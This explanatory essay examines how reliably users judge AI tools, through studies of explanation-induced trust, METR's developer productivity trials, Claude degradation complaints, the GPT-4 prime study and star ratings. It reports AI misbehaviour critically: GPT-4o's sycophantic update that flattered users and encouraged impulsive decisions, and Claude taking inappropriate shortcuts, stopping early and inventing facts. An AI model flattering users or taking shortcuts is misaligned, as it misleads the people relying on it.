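### Longer explanations, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States a series of questions with a language model's answers and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers chose questions of varying difficulty, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

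When participants saw the models' usual explanations, they rated a right answer above a wrong one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time, but users normally don't see those numbers. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version had no explanation, only the answer and the model's level of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate on a pair of one right and one wrong answer was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

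Users also tend to prefer longer answers. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that when two answers are otherwise alike, the average Arena user picks one that is longer by one standard deviation 60% of the time, but picks one rated 10 out of 10 for accuracy over one rated 7 only 57% of the time. A longer answer can be more useful, so this preference isn't always a mistake, but it could lead someone running a vibe-test to choose a wordier model over a slightly more accurate one.

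Explanations can also make people overconfident about how a model behaves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

All these experiments used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so accepting every answer does less harm than it did, but having fewer mistakes doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

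### Why checking is hardest where help is most needed

People who could have produced an answer themselves can usually check it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. Among participants who saw no explanation, those who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem were right 46.7% of the time, close to chance. The 80% figure is rough because the researchers deliberately chose problems that few participants could solve.

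Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the model's answers. The two results are compatible if knowing the particular answer helps but feeling familiar with the subject does not. Palod and colleagues asked about each problem separately and required anyone who claimed to know the solution to write it down before seeing the model's.

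An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative". They may have been slightly informative, since acceptance rose more for right answers, but each figure rests on about 100 judgements, so the difference could be due to chance. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer did better, with participants accepting 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. This improvement could also be due to chance, but asking a chatbot for the case against its own answer takes little effort.

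Users who can't check whether an answer is correct may judge it by how it is written. One ChatGPT user interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) could sometimes tell that an answer was wrong because it was oddly worded, but this method misses errors that are fluently written. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) summarises research in which novice programmers struggled to write good prompts and verify the results. The simulated beginner in the programming experiment had an advantage over them, because when only one of the two programs worked, automatic tests rejected the other. A real beginner without such tests might choose the program that fails because its explanation is clearer.

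Vibe-tests are most trustworthy on tasks where the result is hard to produce but easy to check. For example, someone who can't write a program to sort their photos by date can still see whether the photos are in order. Vibe-tests are least trustworthy when the answer is a credence good, which users can't readily judge even after they receive it, such as advice on whether two medicines are safe together.

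### Turning an impression into a small test

A user can make a vibe-test more reliable by fixing the prompts and deciding what counts as a correct answer before reading the model's answers. Carlini's *My benchmark for large language models* describes a personal collection of nearly 100 such tests, taken from past conversations with models. Most run the code the model writes. In one, the model has to write a program that draws an American flag, and a second model that can read images has to identify the flag. People who don't program can use questions whose answers they already know or can look up.

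ezyang built a similar benchmark from failures. Whenever a leading model fails a task that it seemed capable of, ezyang considers saving the prompt, writing an automatic check and running the task again on other models. This is a good way to notice progress but a poor way to choose between models. Suppose the current model and a rival each fail a random 10% of tasks. A collection of the current model's failures contains nothing that it passed the first time, while the rival will pass 90% of it and look far better, though the two are equally good. For a fair comparison, the collection should also include ordinary tasks, whether or not they went well.

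Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing the user's judgement. A friend can paste the unlabelled answers into a document in random order. The user will still see which answer is longer, so it helps to mark each one right or wrong before considering style.

Users can repeat a prompt to see how much of a result was luck. Fradkin and colleagues had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each. The appeal of a model's answers to the same prompt varied about as much from run to run as the models' particular strengths varied from prompt to prompt, so only 48% of the variation in single answers reflected a model's real advantage on that prompt. Averaging four runs would raise this to about 79%. Repeats are most useful for a task the user does often. For choosing a general assistant, the same number of runs on new prompts is more useful, because it also averages out luck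 and covers more of the user's work.

A written record should include the date, the product and model version, the settings, the prompt and the verdict for every run, even when nothing notable happened. The user can then count the successes, which online posts leave out, and someone else can repeat the test. The user can also rerun the same prompts later if the product seems to have changed. Twenty prompts are still only enough to detect a large difference between two models, but a user who finds no clear winner can reasonably choose on price or style.

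## Programmers who felt faster while the clock showed them slower

A programmer can often check an assistant's code by running it, but can less easily check how much time the assistant saved, because that depends on how long the task would have taken without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' own estimates of the time saved with the results of a randomised trial. The developers thought AI had made them faster, but on average it had made them slower.

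### How the trial worked

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

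Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. Without the coin flip, developers might have given AI the easier tasks, which would have made it look fast even if it saved no time.

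The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and each task took about two hours. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% |

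The measured slowdown was 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw difference was larger, at 34%, because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. The 19% figure corrects for this using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI.

The times that contradicted the developers' impressions were ones they had logged themselves. Screen recordings support those logs. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' logs.

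The recordings also show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and starting again without it.

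### Why experience did not correct them

These developers had better evidence than most users because they had done similar tasks with and without AI. Yet their average estimate of the time AI saves fell only slightly, from 24% before the trial to 20% after it.

None of the developers had done the same task both with and without AI. One developer, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps, such as saving a change) for the first time, noted that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. That may be true, but the developer could only guess at the extra time. Repeating the task without AI wouldn't have been a fair test either, because by then the developer knew the solution.

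Developers would struggle to notice a slowdown by comparing different tasks, because task times vary so widely. The width of the confidence interval implies that about a third of tasks missed their expected time by a factor of 1.85 or more, even after allowing for the developers' forecasts. A 19% slowdown adds 23 minutes to a two-hour task, which is easy to miss among such large differences.

Each developer completed about 15 tasks. If AI slowed every developer by 19%, about three in ten would still find that their own tasks had gone faster with AI, even if they compared their logs correctly. A single developer would need about 200 tasks with AI and 200 without, or roughly 800 hours of work, to have an 80% chance of detecting the slowdown. The trial needed far fewer tasks from each person because it pooled the results of 16 developers.

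The developers were much better at predicting how long tasks would take than at judging how AI affected their speed. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed, and 0.59 when it wasn't. They had years of practice at forecasting because they saw how long each task took, but they never saw how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or vice versa.

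Developers had no way to observe whether AI saved them time, so they may have judged by effort, which would make easier work seem faster. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another hadn't really thought about some of the problems when using it. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because a third developer noticed no difference in it. The developers may also have repeated what they expected before the trial. In *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes Philipp Burckhardt, a participant who still liked to believe that AI hadn't reduced their productivity but accepted that it might have.

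### Objections to the trial

The evidence for a slowdown is modest, because the sample was only sixteen developers and the confidence interval barely excludes no change. The evidence that the developers misjudged their speed is stronger, because their estimate of a 20% saving is far outside the interval. Even if AI added only 2% to their time, their estimate was off by 22 percentage points.

The participants were also unusual, so the 19% figure doesn't apply to programmers in general. They knew their code so well that AI had less to offer them, and it slowed them more on familiar kinds of task. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes a participant who worked on the code of the website LessWrong and didn't feel like a typical open-source developer either.

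The researchers found no clear improvement over the developers' first 50 hours with Cursor. Inexperience may still have contributed to the slowdown, since only 44% had used Cursor before the trial, though almost all had used chatbots. The only developer then known to have more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that more practice might eventually help. A second developer later reported having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial, correcting an earlier answer. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks reduced the gain for experienced users to roughly zero.

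AI might have helped developers do more on each task, even though they took longer. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to how long the task was forecast to take, but this difference could be due to chance, and longer code isn't necessarily better. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others, so extra work probably doesn't explain the slowdown. Code quality looked similar with and without AI.

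Developers may also trade some speed for easier work. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudged speed is the only reason. An extra 23 minutes may be worth it if two hours of work becomes less tiring. But the developers still misjudged the time, and anyone who has to meet a deadline or price a job needs an accurate estimate.

### When people refuse to work without AI

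The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. The LessWrong developer, who took part that February, was already struck by how much the models had improved since then. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, when developers were increasingly using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the new data were unreliable. The experiment covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR estimated that AI changed the returning developers' time by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) and the new developers' time by −4% (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include no change, but the data were unreliable mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing.

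More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

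An experiment could miss a large gain if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose AI halves the time needed for three tasks in ten and saves 5% on the other seven. If all the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 18.5%. If a developer holds back the first three, the experiment measures a saving of only 5%.

METR therefore thinks the estimates probably understate the true gain, and that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Both are plausible given how much the tools had improved. But developers held back tasks based on how much time they expected AI to save, and in the first trial such expectations were wrong on average. Leaving out those tasks hides a large gain only if developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most, and nobody can check that without the missing data. Firmer belief in AI's help also makes its effect harder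 to measure, because people hold back more tasks.

Other problems affected the data. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

People have nevertheless drawn firm conclusions from these results. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, points out that posts wrongly presented the update as evidence of an 18% productivity gain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, makes the opposite mistake. It describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged, when it had gone from a 19% increase in time to an 18% decrease.

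### Felt gains and finished work in 2026

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked instead about the value of their work, in three differently worded questions, respondents reported median gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

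Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works as before the rest of the time. Without AI, the same work would have taken 3.9 weeks, so by that measure this person is 3.9 times as fast. But without AI they might never have built the website, and it may not be worth much. To judge what they gained, they would have to compare their week with the one they would have had without AI, which is even harder to imagine than doing the same task by hand.

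METR warns that survey answers are "not necessarily grounded in reality". Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR found public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to lower their estimates, possibly by too much.

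According to METR, the 2025 trial was still the only study that had collected both estimates and experimental measurements of the same quantity from the same people. So nobody knows whether the gap between felt and measured time has narrowed with newer tools. Other evidence from 2026 mostly compares what people report with how much they produce.

At Anthropic, the median staff member reported a fourfold gain in output in March 2026, and the company later said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR note that others at METR disagree with, estimates that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Its simplest model assumes that researchers spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else, so eight times the code gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8. If AI takes more lines for the same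 job, the gain is smaller. The staff may also be right that AI helps with more than code, in which case the difference between 2.5 and 4 isn't all exaggeration.

Developers who correctly sense that they are coding faster can also misjudge the overall benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare changes at those that adopted AI tools earlier with changes at those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30%, but the number of finished work items didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. A developer who finishes coding early notices the time saved, but much of the added work falls on the reviewer.

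MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern in research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. That is still a substantial gain, but anyone judging by the amount of code alone would expect a much larger one.

### Choosing between AI tools

The 2025 trial compared working with AI to working without it, so it didn't test whether developers can tell which of two AI tools saves them more time. They could misjudge how AI affects their speed and still rank two tools correctly. Suppose tool A cuts a developer's time by 30% and tool B by 20%. If the developer overestimates both savings by 20 percentage points, they seem to be 50% and 40%, and A still ranks first. The ranking can go wrong if the error is larger for one tool. If B is more pleasant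 to use and the developer overestimates its saving by 35 points, B seems to save 55% and looks better than A.

Researchers can compare two AI tools without asking anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants spent eight hours trying to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Participants couldn't hold back tasks because METR chose the task. The result covers only that one task and doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

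Individual developers can run a rougher version of the 2025 trial by listing their tasks, forecasting how long each will take, flipping a coin to choose the tool for each one, and logging the time. If task times vary as much as they did in that trial, about 17 tasks with each tool give an 80% chance of detecting that one makes them 1.8 times as fast as the other. Detecting a 19% difference would take about 200 tasks with each.

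## When users complained that a model had become worse

AI companies often change a product without changing its name. When users say that a model has become worse, they are comparing its answers with their memory of earlier ones, and they usually can't run the earlier version to check. Anthropic has twice investigated complaints that its Claude models had degraded and published the causes it found, so readers can compare users' impressions with the company's own records.

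### Three faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. One of them, starting on August 5, sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

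A faulty setting introduced on August 25 occasionally made models choose words that clearly did not fit. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. At about the same time, an update exposed a bug in the software that translates Anthropic's programs into instructions for its chips. This bug sometimes excluded the most likely next word, and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

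About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a rare error can affect that many people, since someone who sends 45 requests at a constant error rate of 0.8% has a 30% chance of at least one error. But the errors were not spread evenly, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. One user could have a whole conversation on the wrong server while a colleague noticed nothing. Misrouting was also much rarer on Amazon's cloud service, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Users who complained and users who replied that Claude worked fine for them could therefore both have been right.

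Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages also hide rare failures. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower the overall success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic began investigating in late August because the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. An early public notice, quoted by Willison (2025), described a 56.5-hour fault in the Opus 4.1 model that had also affected Opus 4.0. User reports later helped with the diagnosis too. After Anthropic had undone the faulty update for one model, it noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug and undid the update there as well.

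### Three changes in spring 2026

Complaints rose again in March 2026, mostly about Claude Code. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that users said it ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complicated work. In late April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes.

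| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, medium instead of high | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits, but slightly worse performance in the company's tests |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The effort setting controls how much Claude reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic told users about the change in a notice inside the product, and most kept the new default.

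When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, to save time and money. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use did not reveal the bug. Some employees were using a different version from the public one, and two unrelated internal changes made the bug harder to reproduce.

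The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

Users were therefore right that quality had fallen, but these three changes may not fully explain the decline. Nolan quotes a Microsoft research manager who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy". Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, examined five conversations from another user and confirmed that all had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in early February that lets the model decide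 how much to reason. Anthropic's April account does not list it among the causes. The account also omits a complaint mentioned by InfoQ (2026) that Claude Code was handing work to the cheaper Haiku model.

### What the company denied

Many users claimed that Anthropic was weakening Claude on purpose. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* describes speculation that the company wanted to cut costs or save computing power for a stronger model, Mythos. Anthropic denied this, writing in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. It had written in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

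That second statement is hard to accept without qualification, because Anthropic chose the lower effort setting deliberately and knew that it reduced quality somewhat. The denial is more convincing as a statement about motive, since Anthropic said it aimed to shorten waits and make users' allowances last longer. But lower effort also saves computing power, whatever the motive, and users had grounds for suspicion. Nolan reports that Anthropic had suffered outages and tightened its usage limits at busy times.

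The other faults look like accidents, since stray Thai characters save no computing power and the reasoning bug wasted some. The bug stopped the system from reusing work it had already done, which Anthropic thinks is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast. Users can tell from bad answers that a product has become worse, but not why. Those who claimed to know the motive were relying on circumstantial evidence, and people outside the company can't check its denial either.

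The company's early replies did further damage. Users told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit". Some had noticed a real drop in quality and received replies that seemed to deny it.

### One developer's logs

The best-known evidence from users was GitHub issue 42796, a public bug report arguing that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering any more. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. News reports credited Laurenzo with the analysis, but benvanik (2026), who posted the text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, said Claude had produced it from benvanik's own data.

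The analysis covers 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1, containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). Claude read 6.6 files for every edit until February 12, but only 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and the developer interrupted it more than six times as often per tool call.

Logs like these are much better evidence than memory because they include the uneventful sessions. But they come from one developer, whose work changed at the same time. In February benvanik ran one to three sessions at once, on two parts of one project. In March he ran from five to more than ten at once, across ten projects, and requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. Different projects may need a different balance of reading and editing. Reads per edit had also dropped from 21.8 in the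 first week of the record to 6.3 in the second, and the analysis counts both weeks as part of the good period.

The count from a script that caught Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility is also weaker evidence than it looks. The script went off 173 times from March 8 and never before, but benvanik wrote it in response to such incidents, so it may not have been running earlier.

The dates also cast some doubt on Anthropic's explanation. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, about two weeks before the earliest of the three changes. The analysis estimates that Claude's reasoning was 67% shorter by late February. Cherny replied that Anthropic had hidden the reasoning without reducing it, but in these logs it stayed fully visible until March 4. Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better, and so might the change in benvanik's work. Logs from many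 developers could distinguish between these explanations, since their workloads would not all have changed in the same week.

The analysis did not support a popular complaint of spring 2026, that Claude was at its worst during US working hours. After March 8, Claude's estimated reasoning was 18% shorter outside those hours than during them. The text still treats the variation between hours as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when demand was high. One of the hourly figures rests on only 13 measurements, and the rationing explanation is very hard to disprove if short reasoning at any hour counts as evidence for it.

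### How an outsider can check

Independent trackers run a product on a set of tasks every day and publish the share it completes. One of them, Marginlab, gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. If the true pass rate is 58%, the daily result will fall within about 14 percentage points of that on 95% of days. Two consecutive days will differ by about 8 points on average even if nothing has changed. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots such results like share prices, with each bar running from the previous day's figure to the current day's. It also marks the uncertainty, but the format draws attention to daily movements that may be mostly noise.

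Pooling a month's 655 runs reduces Marginlab's margin of error to about 4 points, so a fall from 58% to 54% is barely statistically significant. That calculation treats the 58% as exact. If it came from a similar number of runs, the margin of error on the difference is more than 5 points and the fall could be chance. Anthropic's Claude Code team did confirm a fault, which it had introduced on January 26, 2026 and removed two days later. But 655 runs are about 13 days' worth, so a two-day fault would have had to cut the pass rate by about 26 points on both days to lower the average by 4 points on its own.

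A tracker can also miss a fault that its tasks don't trigger. The reasoning bug of 2026 began only after a session had been idle for an hour, and automated tests normally run without a break. None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude, so a tracker that tested the model through the API would have found nothing wrong. The instruction to write less lasted four days, and at 50 runs a day, the margin of error for that period is about 7 points, too wide to reveal a 3-point drop. A flat line on a tracker is good evidence against a large, general decline, but little evidence against a fault that affects only some people's work.

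As in a comparison of two assistants, a test is much more sensitive if it uses the same questions before and after a change. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. The method counts only flips, which are questions on which one version succeeds and the other fails. If the two versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to be for the better as for the worse.

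In one experiment, researchers gave a small Llama model about 25,000 questions, then repeated them with some of its calculations done less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run. Accuracy fell from 42.4% to 41.7%. About 2,280 answers changed, roughly 1,240 from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided toward wrong answers would occur only about once in 59,000 attempts. Comparing the two overall scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would raise the uncertainty in the drop from 0.19 to 0.44 points.

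Kübler and colleagues report that their tests can detect a drop of 0.3 points, but that result, from a larger Llama model and about 20,000 questions, was borderline. They flagged a model if any of three versions of the test gave a p-value below 5%, and here the three gave 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. Flagging a model on any one of three results also makes false alarms more likely than relying on a single test.

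A familiar prompt can fail even when the model hasn't changed. When the researchers ran an unchanged model a second time as a control, 1.3% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. When they moved it to different chips, 2.7% flipped. Tiny rounding differences can build up and change an answer. The tests correctly flagged neither case as degradation.

Users can apply the same method on a smaller scale. If one answer in five flips between right and wrong, about 120 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop, while a 3-point drop takes about 1,400. Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions that a model always passes or always fails, because they add cost without helping to detect a change. The main obstacle is that users need results from before the change, which anyone who starts testing after the complaints begin won't have.

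### When GPT-4 seemed to forget prime numbers

A badly chosen test can make a false impression look proven. In the months before July 2023, many enthusiasts became convinced from their own use that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared its March and June versions. In the paper's first results, described in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version 2.4%.

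All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested both versions on 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, neither version was checking for divisors, and only the usual answer had changed.

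Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a later version of their paper. The March version then scored 84.0% and the June version 51.1%, about the same as guessing. The gap was much smaller but remained, probably because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no prime factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of these are even, and about 95% have a prime factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easier cases, while the June version called nearly every number composite.

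The two teams agreed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed. When Chen and colleagues asked it to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version about four, usually a bare yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this result. They distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). The distinction matters to someone who suspects that a company has substituted a weaker model, but they acknowledge that it helps little when a user's prompts have stopped working.

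The study still did not confirm a general decline. GPT-4 improved at questions that required combining several facts, and the older GPT-3.5 improved at identifying primes, from 49.6% to 76.2%. Part of GPT-4's measured decline at programming came from extra text around its code, because the original test checked whether the whole output would run, not whether the code was correct. Users may have noticed some of these changes, but a test of prime numbers could not show that GPT-4 had become worse at their work.

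### An update that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations before the release generally looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

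User approval had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the reward signals used in training, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The user trial also measured approval, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people too much. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy.

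The expert testers supplied evidence the ratings didn't, because they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and judged it against that. But their warning was vague, since some were more concerned about tone and style and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence. Their unease was still a good reason to delay the release and test the model's behaviour more closely.

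### When many complaints count as evidence

A popular product attracts complaints even when nothing has changed. Suppose a million people each give an assistant 40 tasks a week, and it fails at random on 5% of them. The average person will see two failures a week, but about 14,000 people will see at least six. They have reason to think the assistant has got worse, and the following week a different 14,000 or so will think the same. Since people are also more likely to post about failures than successes, the number of complaints means little unless readers know how many are normal. In both of its investigations, Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation.

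A sudden rise in complaints is more informative than a gradual one. Axios mentions habituation as another possible explanation for complaints, in which people expect more of a tool and notice more of its flaws as they get used to it. Habituation should affect people at different times, depending on when they started, whereas a fault affects old and new users from the same date. But a viral post can also cause a sudden rise by prompting thousands of people to look for problems in the same week. Complaints written before the post are therefore better evidence than later ones, and independent reports are better evidence than repetitions of the same claim.

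Specific complaints help to rule out other explanations. "Claude feels lazy" could be the result of a fault, a harder project or a user's disappointment. Growing used to a model can't explain Thai characters in an English answer, and is unlikely to explain why an assistant becomes forgetful only after an hour's break. A useful report gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the request, and describes how the tool used to respond.

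Other people also need to be able to reproduce the problem. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples enabled it to find and fix the 2026 faults. But one good response doesn't refute a complaint, because some of the 2025 faults appeared only intermittently. Several people running the same prompt ten times each would learn much more, especially if one of them had saved results from a month earlier.

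Users can respond before they have proof. If several unconnected people report the same specific failure within a few days, it makes sense to check more of the tool's work, confirm that its settings haven't changed and rerun some saved prompts. Users can take these precautions without knowing why the tool has changed, and they waste little effort if the complaints turn out to be wrong.

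## Amazon ratings compared with laboratory scores

Disputes over whether an AI model has got worse are hard to settle, partly because users rarely record their impressions in a form that others can count. Shoppers routinely do this when they rate products from one to five stars. Laboratories have run comparative tests on many of the same household goods, so researchers can check the average ratings against the test results.

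The best-known comparison is *Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016). According to TED's *Use online reviews to decide what to buy?* (2019), de Langhe became interested after choosing a well-reviewed $300 car seat for his newborn son over a $50 seat from an unknown brand. He later found that Consumer Reports, an American organisation that buys and tests products, had scored the cheaper seat much higher for crash protection and ease of use.

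He and his colleagues gathered 344,157 Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories, including bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors, and compared each product's average rating with its Consumer Reports score. They used categories in which buyers largely agree on what counts as better, such as smoke alarms, which buyers want to detect smoke reliably.

### How weak the link was

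Of two products, the one with the higher Amazon rating performed better in laboratory tests only 57% of the time, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even when the ratings differed by more than one star, the higher-rated product performed better only about 65% of the time, The Conversation reports.

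If ratings and test scores both follow a bell curve, 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. A shopper who always bought the top-rated of ten products would on average get one that scores about a third of a standard deviation above the category average. This is a small gain for a cue that shoppers rely on so heavily.

*User Ratings Are Unreliable* (Low, 2016) reproduces an Ars Technica report, which adds that the correlation was negative in about a third of the categories. Chance could account for many of these negative results, because the data contain only about 11 products per category. With so few, a true correlation of 0.2 would come out negative more than a quarter of the time.

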